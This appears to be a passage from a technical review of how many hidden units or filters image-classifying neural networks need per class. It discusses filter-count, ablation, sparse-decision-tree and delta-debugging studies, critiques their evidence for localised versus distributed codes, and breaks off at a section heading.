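The count is the smallest tested number of filters, k, that reaches a chosen share of the average precision achieved with all the filters. The tested values of k go from 50 to 80 to 100, so a count of 80 means that 50 filters were too few and 80 were enough. The table gives the counts for shares of 50% and 90%, in conv-5 and in fc-7, the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units.

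| Class | conv-5, pre-trained (half / 90%) | conv-5, fine-tuned (half / 90%) | fc-7, pre-trained (half / 90%) | fc-7, fine-tuned (half / 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 1 / 15 | 1 / 10 | 1 / 17 | 1 / 2 |
| cat | 2 / 20 | 2 / 20 | 1 / 31 | 1 / 8 |
| bicycle | 3 / 35 | 1 / 30 | 1 / 40 | 1 / 7 |
| aeroplane | 15 / 40 | 10 / 35 | 1 / 33 | 1 / 6 |
| cow | 15 / 100 | 10 / 50 | 6 / 40 | 2 / 27 |
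| sofa | 25 / 100 | 15 / 80 | 5 / 40 | 3 / 40 |
| median of all 20 | 10 / 40 | 5 / 35 | 2 / 36 | 1 / 7.5 |

Agrawal and colleagues say that most classes need around 30 to 40 conv-5 filters to reach 90% of full performance. This is true of 11 of the 20 classes in the fine-tuned network but only eight in the pre-trained one, where nine classes need more.

Reaching half of full performance is much easier, especially for common classes. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the class's share of the boxes. People are the most common objects in PASCAL, so a random ranking already gets partway to half of full performance for "person", which makes needing only one filter less impressive than it looks.

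In fc-7, a single unit reached half of full performance for seven classes in the pre-trained network and 18 in the fine-tuned one. No fc-7 count is above 40, and eight of the pre-trained network's counts for reaching 90% of full performance are exactly 40. The search may have stopped at 40, so the true counts for those classes could be higher.

The fc-7 result can be reconciled with the earlier experiments of Gale and colleagues on small networks, although the two seem to conflict. Those networks learned far fewer localist units when the output layer had one unit per class, as AlexNet's does, and they concluded in 2018 that localist units are very unlikely in the layer just before the output. A localist unit must separate its class completely from all the others, but a unit can reach half of full performance without coming close to complete separation.

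### Whether classes share their filters

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that conv-5 has a few filters resembling grandmother cells but is mostly a distributed code. They argue that most classes need many filters and that different classes use different ones. They took the 50 filters with the largest weights for each class and counted how many each pair of classes shared. Two random sets of 50 would share about ten filters (19.5%). They report little overlap, with more between related classes.

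Little overlap between the filters for different classes is weak evidence for a distributed code. In the definition by Hinton and colleagues, each element of a distributed code helps represent many entities, so classes should share many filters. If each of the 20 classes had its own 12 filters, they would take up 240 of the 256 with no overlap. Needing 35 filters for a class rules out a code with one filter per class, but it doesn't show that the code is distributed, because all 35 could be dedicated to that class.

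The overlap test also has limited ability to detect dedicated groups. Twenty lists of 50 filters have 1,000 places but only 256 filters to fill them, so each filter is on almost four lists on average. A filter on m lists is shared by m(m − 1)/2 pairs of classes. Even if the places are spread as evenly as possible, the shared filters counted over all 190 pairs total 1,464. The average overlap is therefore at least 7.7 filters per pair, or 15.4%, which is not far below the 19.5% expected by chance. If a network had 12 dedicated filters per class, the other 38 places on each list would go to filters that hardly matter, and these would produce most of the overlap.

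In the pre-trained network, the numbers of conv-5 filters that the 20 classes need for 90% of full performance add up to 970. That is nearly four times the number of filters in the layer, so the groups must overlap heavily. The counts for half of full performance add up to only 191, so those groups could be separate. The fine-tuned fc-7 groups for 90% could be separate too, because their counts add up to 237 out of 4,096 units. The case for a distributed code is therefore stronger in conv-5 than in fc-7. Even in conv-5, it depends on the groups being about as small as possible, because 20 groups averaging 12 filters would fit without sharing any.

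### What retraining changes

Agrawal and colleagues replace AlexNet's entire readout with a linear classifier that they retrain for every subset of filters. Their counts therefore show how much information about a class a linear classifier can extract from a few filters, not how many filters AlexNet itself relies on. Retraining also avoids having to choose values to stand in for the missing filters' outputs, because the classifier never receives those outputs.

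The ranking may also miss the best filters. If two filters respond almost identically, the first classifier can split the weight between them, so both may rank low even though either would be useful alone. This is another reason the counts are upper bounds.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) applied the same procedure to a much wider range of concepts. They used Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, colours and scenes. The number of filters needed in AlexNet's conv-5 depended on both the task and the concept. When the task was to detect whether an image contained a concept, accuracy stopped improving at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. When the task was to mark the concept's pixels, 8 filters were enough for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

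They also compared the best single filter with a weighted combination of all 256. The combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts in detection and 75.7% in marking pixels. The exceptions are poor evidence that a single filter encodes a concept. Of the 133 exceptions in detection, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, so the combination had probably overfitted.

Some concepts shared filters. For example, one conv-5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Shared filters may help explain why "cow" needed so many filters in the earlier study, because a torso filter separates cows from bicycles but not from sheep or horses, which are also PASCAL classes.

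### Removing filters from the trained network

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that Agrawal and colleagues counted sufficient filters but did not test which ones the network needs. Morcos and colleagues removed filters and units one at a time by setting them to zero, without retraining the network. This did less damage than setting them to their average value.

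They wanted to know whether the most class-selective filters matter most. Their selectivity index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where μ_max is the filter's average response to its preferred class and μ_−max is its average response to all the others. The index is 0 if the filter responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from removal. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for a network trained on MNIST and −0.428 for one trained on CIFAR-10, where the more selective filters tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation.

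However, average accuracy can hide large effects on single classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed filters from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one conv-5 filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". For more than half of the conv-5 filters, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A filter's selectivity did predict the largest drop its removal caused in any class, which reconciles the two studies.

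Zhou and colleagues also removed filters in groups, choosing each one to reduce accuracy on a given class as much as possible. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of filters at random had a negligible effect.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested both sufficiency and necessity with the readout fixed. They used a VGG16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place, with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the filters by how much removing each one worsened performance, then either kept only the top 20 or removed only those 20. They measured how well the network could tell the class from all the others, where guessing scores 50%.

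| Filters in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0 | not reported |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The four most important filters for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all the classes, keeping only the top 20 filters lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, while removing those 20 reduced accuracy to 53.0%, close to guessing. The top 20 are therefore nearly sufficient to recognise a class. The other 492 cannot replace them with the existing readout, though they might after retraining.

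These groups are small, but their filters cannot each be dedicated to one class. With 20 filters for each of 365 classes, the groups have 7,300 members in total, drawn from only 512 filters, so the average filter belongs to about 14 groups. The ski resort results also suggest sharing. That class makes up 1/365 of a balanced test set, so losing it completely could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Removing its top 20 filters lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, so other classes must have suffered too. A small group can therefore be both nearly sufficient and necessary for a class, even though its filters also serve many other classes.

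### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing filters shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether it had to learn selective filters. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested, and accuracy in the ResNet18 eventually fell to about 25%.

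Networks can therefore classify well without highly selective filters. An ordinary network may still rely on the selective filters it happens to learn, so this does not contradict Zhou and Bau. The importance of selectivity may also vary during training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning in the first few epochs (passes through the training data).

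Much larger networks also contain a selective minority. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that respond similarly across independently trained models, including vision transformers with up to 5 billion parameters. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many units would have about three to five times as many shared ones. The shared units became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. These results suggest that a single description, distributed or localised, may not fit every unit in a layer, though the study did not count how many units a class needs.

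### Whether large weights identify important features

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that the filters with the largest weights in their linear classifier were the most useful. Zhou and colleagues found some support for a similar idea inside AlexNet, where the total size of a filter's own weights helped predict the damage from removing it. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, by Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), tests the idea for single weights, which the paper calls neurons. Chen and colleagues ranked the weights of trained networks by size and, separately, by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with 10% expected by chance.

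They then removed bands of weights and retrained the rest. Accuracy did not recover after they removed the largest tenth. In the two ResNets they tested, the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the largest tenth. Size therefore identifies a few crucial weights but is a poor guide to the importance of most others. The overlap figure is less reliable for large networks, where removing one weight changes accuracy by little more than noise.

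These results do not transfer directly to Agrawal's ranking, which used the weights of a new linear classifier and kept or dropped whole filters. But they give another reason to doubt that the k top-ranked filters are the best set of k. A method that chooses filters for how well they work together could find smaller groups.

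## Hidden units kept by a sparse decision tree: LeNet5 on MNIST and VGG16 on ImageNet classes

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, select hidden units as a group instead of ranking them one by one. They train a decision tree to replace the last layers of a network, with a penalty that leaves many hidden units unused, and then check whether the original network still works without those units. They first presented the method in 2021 and published a full account in 2023. They applied it to both MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs, so it allows the most direct comparison of the two datasets at the level of hidden units.

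### The two networks

The MNIST network is LeNet5, a small convolutional design from the 1990s, which misclassified 0.61% of the 10,000 test digits. Hada and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained VGG16 on 16 ImageNet classes, including goldfish, lion, school bus and coral reef. Each class had 1,000 training images and 200 test images, all 64 by 64 pixels. This network misclassified 6.79% of the test images.

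They divided each network after its last convolutional layer, so that the fully connected layers form the readout. In both networks, that last convolutional layer has a 4 by 4 grid of positions, with 50 filters in LeNet5 (800 units) and 512 in VGG16 (8,192 units). Each unit is one filter at one position, so a filter that responds to wheels counts as 16 units, and the tree may keep it only in the bottom left of the picture. Agrawal and colleagues instead reduced each AlexNet filter to a single number before counting.

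### How the tree chooses units

A decision tree sorts an image through a series of two-way decisions. The image starts at the top node, called the root, goes left or right at each decision node, and ends at a leaf, which gives it a class. In the most common kind of tree, each decision compares a single unit with a threshold. In an oblique tree, decision node i computes a weighted sum of the units' activations z and sends the image to the right if

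$$w_i \cdot z + b_i \ge 0.$$

The tree is sparse if most of the weights in each w are exactly zero. A unit with zero weight at every node does not affect the tree's answer.

Training looks for a tree T that makes few mistakes and has small weights:

$$\min_T\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(y_n, T(z_n)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert_1 .$$

L is 1 if the tree gives training image n the wrong class and 0 otherwise. The second term, called an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of all the weights. Reducing a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 1.02 to 1.01, so the penalty keeps pushing small weights down until they reach zero. A penalty on squared weights would hardly affect a weight that is already small. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger and usually gives a tree that uses fewer units.

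The tree learns from the true labels instead of the network's predictions. Hada and colleagues regard the two as equivalent, because both networks make almost no mistakes on the training images.

Finding the best tree is NP-hard. *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, 2018) introduced a method that improves one level of the tree at a time.

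1. Start with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights. For VGG16, this tree had 127 nodes.
2. Give each leaf the most common class among the training images that reach it.
3. Move up one level. For each image that reaches a decision node, check which branch would lead to the right class. If both branches would, or neither, ignore the image, because the decision makes no difference to it.
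4. Train a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to send each of the other images down the correct branch.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps up to the root, then start again from the leaves. Stop when the tree no longer improves, and remove branches that no image reaches.

Two nodes on the same level never receive the same image, so the program can train them separately. The method reaches a local optimum, where changing one level at a time brings no improvement, but a better tree may exist. The number of units in the tree is therefore another upper bound on the number needed.

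LeNet5's layers do most of the class separation before the tree is applied. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali's sparse oblique tree, trained on the raw pixels of MNIST, needed 37 decision nodes and misclassified 5.69% of the test digits. The tree that Hada and colleagues trained on LeNet5's units has 13 nodes and an error of 1.67%.

### Units that preserve the classification

Hada and colleagues tested the units each tree uses by setting all the others to zero and running the original network with its readout unchanged. The VGG16 tree uses 1,366 of the 8,192 units, and the network's predictions stayed almost the same without the rest. The LeNet5 tree uses 505 of 800 units, and zeroing the others again had little effect on the network's predictions.

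These are global subsets. A chart of predicted classes before and after masking shows that they preserve nearly all predictions, but not necessarily every one. Hada and colleagues did not try to remove more units from the 1,366 or the 505, so neither set is necessarily minimal.

The same study also reports "around 200" for VGG16 and "around 40" for LeNet5, but these numbers come from a different experiment, in which the masks change the predicted class instead of preserving it.

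| | LeNet5 on MNIST | VGG16 on 16 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 800 | 8,192 |
| Test error of the network (%) | 0.61 | 6.79 |
| Test error of the tree (%) | 1.67 | 7.90 |
| Units that preserve the classification | 505 (63%) | 1,366 (17%) |
| Units critical to a redirecting mask | about 40 (5%) | about 200 (2.4%) |

By both measures, the digits need fewer units than the photographs but a larger share of the layer.

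### Masks that redirect predictions

The second experiment tests whether the units affect the network as the tree's weights imply. Suppose a decision node computes 2a + b − 3c, where a, b and c are the activations of three units, and sends the image to the right if the result is at least zero. Activations in these layers are never negative, so masking the third unit sends every image to the right. Hada and colleagues worked out such masks for whole paths through the tree and applied them to the original network.

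Some masks were meant to make the network assign every image to the same class. They succeeded for all 16 ImageNet classes and worked very well for the digits. Others were meant to stop the network from predicting one chosen class while leaving its other predictions unchanged. These generally worked, though better for some classes than others, and some images were still assigned the chosen class. A third kind was meant to change the prediction from one class to a similar one, such as from airliner to warplane or from fire engine to school bus. Most images of the first class changed as intended, and a few went to other classes.

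The results show that these units affect the original network's predictions roughly as the tree implies. The masks that remove a single class are the strongest evidence, because each has to change the prediction for one class and preserve the predictions for 15 others. Sending every image to one class is weaker evidence, because an experimenter could do the same by overwriting the whole layer with the activations from a single photograph of a lion, without learning which units matter.

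The 200 units are not a sufficient subset for recognising a class. A mask that makes the network label every image "lion", including goldfish and school buses, leaves it unable to recognise lions. The 20 filters per class that Bau and colleagues kept in their scene network passed a harder test, because the network still had to distinguish the chosen class from all the others.

The size of the masks also suggests that the groups overlap. If the mask for each of the 16 ImageNet classes depends on about 200 units, the masks use about 3,200 units in total, counting repeats, but the tree has only 1,366. The average unit then belongs to at least two masks. Overlap is natural in a tree because classes on the same branch share their first few decisions. A unit that helps separate vehicles from animals also helps redirect images to any vehicle class. On MNIST, ten masks of 40 units total only 400,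 so those groups could in principle be separate.

### Whether digits need fewer units than photographs

The penalty has a large effect on the counts. Hada and colleagues trained trees with a range of penalties and chose one that was accurate and sparse. For VGG16, three of these trees had the following sizes and errors.

| λ | Units used | Share of the layer (%) | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
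|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,423 | 54 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| 1 (the chosen tree) | 1,366 | 17 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| 33 | 408 | 5 | 1.8 | 9.6 |

The number of units falls by a factor of almost 11 from the first tree to the last, while the test error rises by about two percentage points. Judging by the first tree, classifying the photographs would take nearly as large a share of the layer as classifying the digits. The last tree uses fewer units than the 505 for MNIST, which reverses the order of the absolute counts, though a sparser MNIST tree might reverse it again. The 9.6% is the error of the 408-unit tree, which is a retrained readout, and not the error of VGG16 with the other 7,784 units masked.

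A follow-up from the same university shows how much the count can depend on the penalty. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) trained a version of LeNet5 on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. They added a second setting that controls whether the penalty falls more heavily on decisions near the root or near the leaves. Changing it reduced the tree's non-zero weights from about 5,000 to 220. They describe the test error as similar over a wide range of settings, although the 220-weight tree lies just outside that range.

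The chosen trees have λ = 20 for LeNet5 and λ = 1 for VGG16. Using the same λ for both would not make the comparison fair, because its effect also depends on the number of training images and the size of the activations. Comparing trees that lose the same amount of accuracy would be more useful. In absolute terms the chosen trees do, since each has a test error about 1.1 percentage points above its network's. The relative increases in error differ considerably, however. The LeNet5 tree misclassifies 167 test digits, compared with 61 for the network, while the VGG16 tree misclassifies about 253 test images, compared with 217. A tree as close to LeNet5 in relative terms as the VGG16 tree is to VGG16 would probably need even more of LeNet5's units, which would widen the gap between the shares of units kept.

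MNIST should need slightly fewer units because separating ten classes takes fewer decisions than separating 16. This does not explain the whole difference in absolute counts, since the trees keep about 51 units per digit and 85 per ImageNet class. These averages are only a rough correction because classes can share units.

Layer width probably explains more of the difference in shares. VGG16's layer has about ten times as many units as LeNet5's, and the network was probably pretrained on all thousand ImageNet classes, as is usual, rather than only the 16 in this experiment. Units that help distinguish dog breeds or kinds of musical instrument would be of little use here, so the tree could drop them without losing accuracy. The 83% of units left unused would then mostly reflect the mismatch between a layer built for a thousand classes and a task with 16. Training the same architecture from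 scratch on the 16 classes would show how much of the surplus comes from pretraining.

The images are also only 64 by 64 pixels, less than a tenth of the pixels VGG16 normally receives, and many of the 16 classes look very different from one another, which makes them easier to classify. The result therefore gives little idea of how many units VGG16 would need for all thousand classes at full size.

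Counting filters instead of units could also change the result. Each VGG16 filter has 16 positions, so the 1,366 units could come from as few as 86 of the 512 filters or from all of them. If they come from all 512, the network may need every filter even though it can do without 83% of its units. Similarly, the 505 LeNet5 units could come from as few as 32 of the 50 filters or from all 50.

The results indicate that both networks can classify their images with only some of this layer's units, and that the wider layer can do without a larger share of them. They don't show that photographs themselves need more units than digits, or a smaller share of a layer.

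### Decisions based on one unit

Trees that use a single unit for each decision are a simple way to check for localised codes. If every class had one unit that responded only to that class, a tree could separate 16 classes with 15 single-unit decisions. Hada and colleagues used CART, a standard algorithm, to train a single-unit tree on the VGG16 units. It grew to 1,381 nodes, used 619 units and misclassified 21.2% of the test images. The sparse oblique tree with 408 units had 31 nodes and less than half the error rate.

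CART chooses each decision without reconsidering earlier ones, so some of this failure could be due to the algorithm. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trained single-unit trees on Fashion MNIST with the same level-by-level method they used for oblique trees. Even with this better algorithm, the best single-unit tree had an error of 21.8% with 4,400 nodes, compared with 11.7% for an oblique tree with 23 nodes.

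This counts against a code with one dedicated unit per class, in line with what Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet. But the test is rather strict, because each unit covers only one position. Even if a filter responded only to lions, any one of its units would miss a lion elsewhere in the picture. The trees also don't rule out small dedicated groups, since an oblique decision can combine the units of a group, while a single-unit decision cannot.

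### The rotation control

Hada and colleagues then asked whether the small counts depend on using the network's own units. They multiplied the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix Q, which replaces the 8,192 units with 8,192 weighted sums of them. This loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q recovers the original activations.

An orthogonal matrix also preserves weighted sums, in the sense that

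$$(Qw) \cdot (Qz) = w \cdot z .$$

Every decision that a tree can make with the units can therefore be made exactly with the mixtures, but the number of nonzero weights may differ. For example, in a layer with two units, a decision that uses only the first unit has weights (1, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same decision has weights of about (0.71, 0.71), so it uses both mixtures and its L1 penalty rises from 1 to about 1.41.

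Without a penalty, the tree had the same error before and after the rotation, as the formula predicts. With λ = 1, the tree used all 8,192 mixtures and had the same test error, 7.9%, as the tree that used only 1,366 of the original units. Raising λ made no difference over a wide range, but at λ = 45 the tree suddenly shrank to 335 mixtures and its test error rose to 11.3%.

The rotation shows that the information a tree needs is more concentrated in the original units than in these mixtures. If the representation were not aligned with individual units, the counts would have been similar in both cases. This is evidence that the network's units are partly aligned with distinctions between classes, and it is the study's best evidence that the small counts reflect a property of the units themselves.

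However, the last result also shows that a small count requires little alignment. After thorough mixing, 335 mixtures, or 4% of the total, are enough to classify 88.7% of the test images correctly. The 408-unit tree on the original activations reaches 90.4%, a difference of about 57 of the 3,200 test images, and the rotated tree uses somewhat fewer features. A few hundred mixtures do nearly as well as a few hundred units, even though an arbitrary mixture of 8,192 units is not a dedicated lion detector. Most of the reduction from 8,192 to a few hundred must therefore come from redundancy in the layer or the ease of the task, and only part of it from what individual units respond to.

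The control also doesn't show why the original units do better than the mixtures, because the matrix mixes all the filters and all the positions at once. The original units might do better because each filter responds to something useful for particular classes, or because each unit covers a particular part of the picture and the mixtures combine these parts. Mixing only the filters, separately at each position, would distinguish these explanations. Hada and colleagues also used one fixed matrix, built from sine waves, so other rotations could give somewhat different results. Some rotation might need fewer features than the original units do, if the classes lie along directions that combine several units.

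VGG16's architecture treats individual units as special, because the layer ends by setting each unit's negative values to zero. The layer could therefore never output the rotated activations, many of which would be negative, although VGG16 could have learned some other dense code. This means the architecture can't be ruled out, as Hada and colleagues do when they argue that VGG16 could have learned mixed features and that the reason it did not must lie in the training algorithm or the objective.

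### What a mimic can explain

The tree is a mimic, a simpler model trained to do the same job as part of the network. One objection is that studying a mimic explains only the mimic, since the tree may rely on a unit that the network's own readout hardly uses. Hada and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they confirmed in the original network what they learned from the tree.

The reply is convincing for sufficiency, because VGG16 itself classified the images with only the 1,366 units. It is also fairly convincing for the redirecting masks, but it doesn't cover everything Hada and colleagues read from the tree. In the 408-unit tree, for example, airliners and warplanes share a branch with cars and buses, while ships, killer whales and bald eagles share another. They suggest that the classes group by typical background, and that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road.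 That would fit the reliance on backgrounds that Carter and colleagues reported, but it is an inference from the tree, and VGG16's readout scores all 16 classes at once without having to separate them in any order.

A mimic's low error does not guarantee that its weights describe what the network does. Hada and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same units, with an L1 penalty that made about 83% of its weights zero. Its test error was 9.8%, close to that of the 408-unit tree. They then used its weights to build masks that should send every image to one class, but the masks failed for every class. They conclude that the linear model cannot identify class-specific units, though their way of building masks may also suit trees better.

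The clearest demonstration of this problem comes from a larger network, ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 units, each of which averages one filter's output over the whole image. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced the ordinary dense readout, in which every unit can affect every class, with a sparse linear one. Using 20 to 30 units per class for all thousand ImageNet classes caused little loss of accuracy. They then took the ten units with the largest weights for each class and either kept only those or removed only those. Places-10 in the table is a set of photographs of ten kinds of place.

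| Dataset and readout | Accuracy with all units (%) | With only the top ten (%) | Without the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Places-10, dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Places-10, sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

With the sparse readout, the top ten units are nearly sufficient, and accuracy collapses without them. With the dense readout on the same layer, the top ten units and the remaining 2,038 are each sufficient on their own for more than half of the ImageNet images, and either group gives almost full accuracy on Places-10. The sparse readout depends on a few units because it was trained to, even though the others also carry the information. Studying it alone could therefore wrongly suggest that only a few units matter for each class.

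This matters for the claim by Hada and colleagues that 83% of VGG16's units are "practically redundant", though they allow that some of these units may help with a few unusual images. Their test shows that the 1,366 units in the tree are enough for the readout, but many other sets of that size might also be enough. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of several near-identical units and drop the rest, although any of them would have worked. Masking the 1,366 units and keeping the other 6,826 would show whether the network depends on the units in the tree or whether they are just one of several adequate sets. The Places-10 result suggests that the second outcome is quite possible when a wide layer is used for few classes.

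Hada and colleagues trained trees from five random starting points and obtained very similar results. They did not examine how much the results would change if the network were retrained from different starting weights.

In the scene network that Bau and colleagues studied directly rather than through a mimic, the same units were both sufficient and necessary. They also found that removing the least important filters could improve accuracy on a single class, so some units that a sparse tree drops may carry evidence against the correct class.

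### Small groups and single classes

Hada and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that small groups of specific units encode information for particular decisions. They suggest that the groups are so small partly because the networks are overparameterised, meaning they have many more weights than their tasks require. *Approaches to Interpret Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation on the same approach, concludes that only a small subset of a network's thousands of neurons is associated with a specific class.

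Overparameterisation is a plausible explanation for the surplus units, but it can produce small sufficient subsets in two ways. The network might leave most units idle, which would suit a localised code, or it might spread the same information over many units so that a small sample is enough, which would suit a distributed one. The number of units in the tree does not distinguish between these possibilities. Masking with zeros complicates the matter further, because these units are often at zero already, and masking them then changes nothing.

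Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán point out that the Fashion MNIST tree uses only 32 of the layer's 400 units to distinguish sneakers from bags, but 193 to distinguish coats from shirts. This makes sense, because coats and shirts look much more alike. But separating sneakers from bags is only the last of four decisions that lead to "sneaker", and the earlier three use 122, 143 and 148 units. Together the four decisions have 445 non-zero weights, more than the layer has units, so some units must be used in more than one decision. Recognising a sneaker among all ten classes takes at least 148 units in this tree, and could take nearly the whole layer.

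Their masks also support a weaker form of specialisation, in which different sets of units favour different classes. When they kept only the units with non-zero weights at one decision node and ran the original network on the Fashion MNIST images, the network could classify only certain classes, as the tree predicted. They conclude that relatively small sets of neurons are "entirely responsible" for classification into specific classes, but that would also require that the network cannot recognise those classes without those neurons.

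In the sparse readout of Wong and colleagues, the classes cannot all have their own units, just as the 20-filter groups in the scene network could not all be separate. At 20 units per class, a thousand classes would need 20,000 units without sharing, but the layer has only 2,048, so each unit must serve about ten classes on average. The same arithmetic cannot show whether classes share units in the VGG16 experiment, because 8,192 units are plenty for each of the 16 classes to have its own.

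Hada and colleagues also compare their results with 2019 experiments on mice by Carrillo-Reid and colleagues and by Marshel and colleagues. Groups of around 20 neurons in the mice's primary visual cortex seemed to code for specific properties or behaviours. Stimulating those neurons directly, with no visual input, triggered the same behaviour as seeing the stimulus. Hada and colleagues see the redirecting masks as the counterpart of this stimulation, since both produce a response by controlling a small number of neurons.

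It is reasonable to compare the two interventions, but the numbers count different things. The 20 neurons are cells that an experimenter activated, while the 200 units in VGG16 are those whose values a mask depends on, and the mask silences many of them. The VGG16 units that the mask does not control also continue to respond to the photograph, whereas the mice saw no image. Both experiments show that a small group can trigger a response. Experimenters would need to silence the 20 neurons while the animal looks at the picture to show that it normally depends on them, and record their responses to many other stimuli to show that they are dedicated to one.

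## Feature maps needed for a single image: delta debugging

The units in a sparse decision tree have to work for a whole dataset, but a single image may need far fewer, because the network only has to classify that one correctly. In February 2026, Khadka and colleagues introduced DD-CAM, which looks for a 1-minimal set of internal features that keeps one image's top class. In convolutional networks, the features are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. In vision transformers, they are the patch tokens, each of which corresponds to a square of the image. The readout stays fixed, and there is no confidence threshold.

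DD-CAM turns the result into a heatmap. A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap made by weighting each feature map by its importance to the class, adding the weighted maps together, and enlarging the sum to the size of the photograph. Most CAM methods use all the maps in the layer, but DD-CAM uses only those in the 1-minimal set.

### How delta debugging works

The DD in DD-CAM stands for delta debugging, a technique software engineers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller applied it to an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser, and needed 57 test runs to find a single line that was enough to cause the crash. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) used the technique to shrink a model's input without changing the prediction. DD-CAM applies it to hidden features inside the network.

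1. Split the current set of features into two parts and test each part alone. If one is sufficient, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither is, test what remains after removing each part in turn. If one of these remainders is sufficient, continue with it, using parts of the same size.
3. If no remainder is sufficient either, split the set into twice as many parts and test again. Stop when every part is a single feature and none can go.

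Khadka and colleagues illustrate the search with eight units, of which the prediction needs only units 2 and 4. In this example, the standard algorithm runs as follows.

| Current set | Sets tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | sufficient, so discard 5 to 8 |
| 1 to 4 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | neither is sufficient, so split into single units |
| 1 to 4 | {1}, {2}, {3} and {4} | none is sufficient, so test remainders |
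| 1 to 4 | {2, 3, 4} | sufficient, so discard 1 |
| 2 to 4 | {2, 4} | sufficient, so discard 3 |
| 2 and 4 | none, since {2} and {4} have already failed | stop |

The search takes nine tests, although eight units have 256 subsets. Zeller proves that the result is always 1-minimal and that the search takes at most n² + 3n tests for n features. If a single feature is sufficient, and so is every set containing it, the search takes at most 2 log₂ n tests. For a layer of 512 feature maps, these limits are 263,680 and 18 tests.

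DD-CAM uses this procedure where features interact, as in VGG networks, which have several fully connected layers after the last feature maps, and transformers, which mix information between patches before the readout. Kumbhakern, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that the search could repeat less and still give a 1-minimal result, because it doesn't have to go back over earlier features until each part is a single feature.

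Delta debugging is guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient subset only under certain assumptions, and Tao and Xue (2025) point out in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* that these may fail in practice. One is monotonicity, which means that adding features to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. Another is unambiguity, which means that the features common to two sufficient subsets are also sufficient. If a network met both conditions, one smallest subset would lie inside every other sufficient subset, and masking each feature on its own would be enough to identify that subset.

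Redundancy violates unambiguity. In the four-unit example from the first section, {A} and {B, C} are both sufficient but share no units. Khadka and colleagues' claim that their heatmaps show "only the most essential features" is therefore too strong. Each feature in the set is needed as long as the features outside it stay masked, but a different set might preserve the prediction without any of them.

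### Zero as a fill for hidden features

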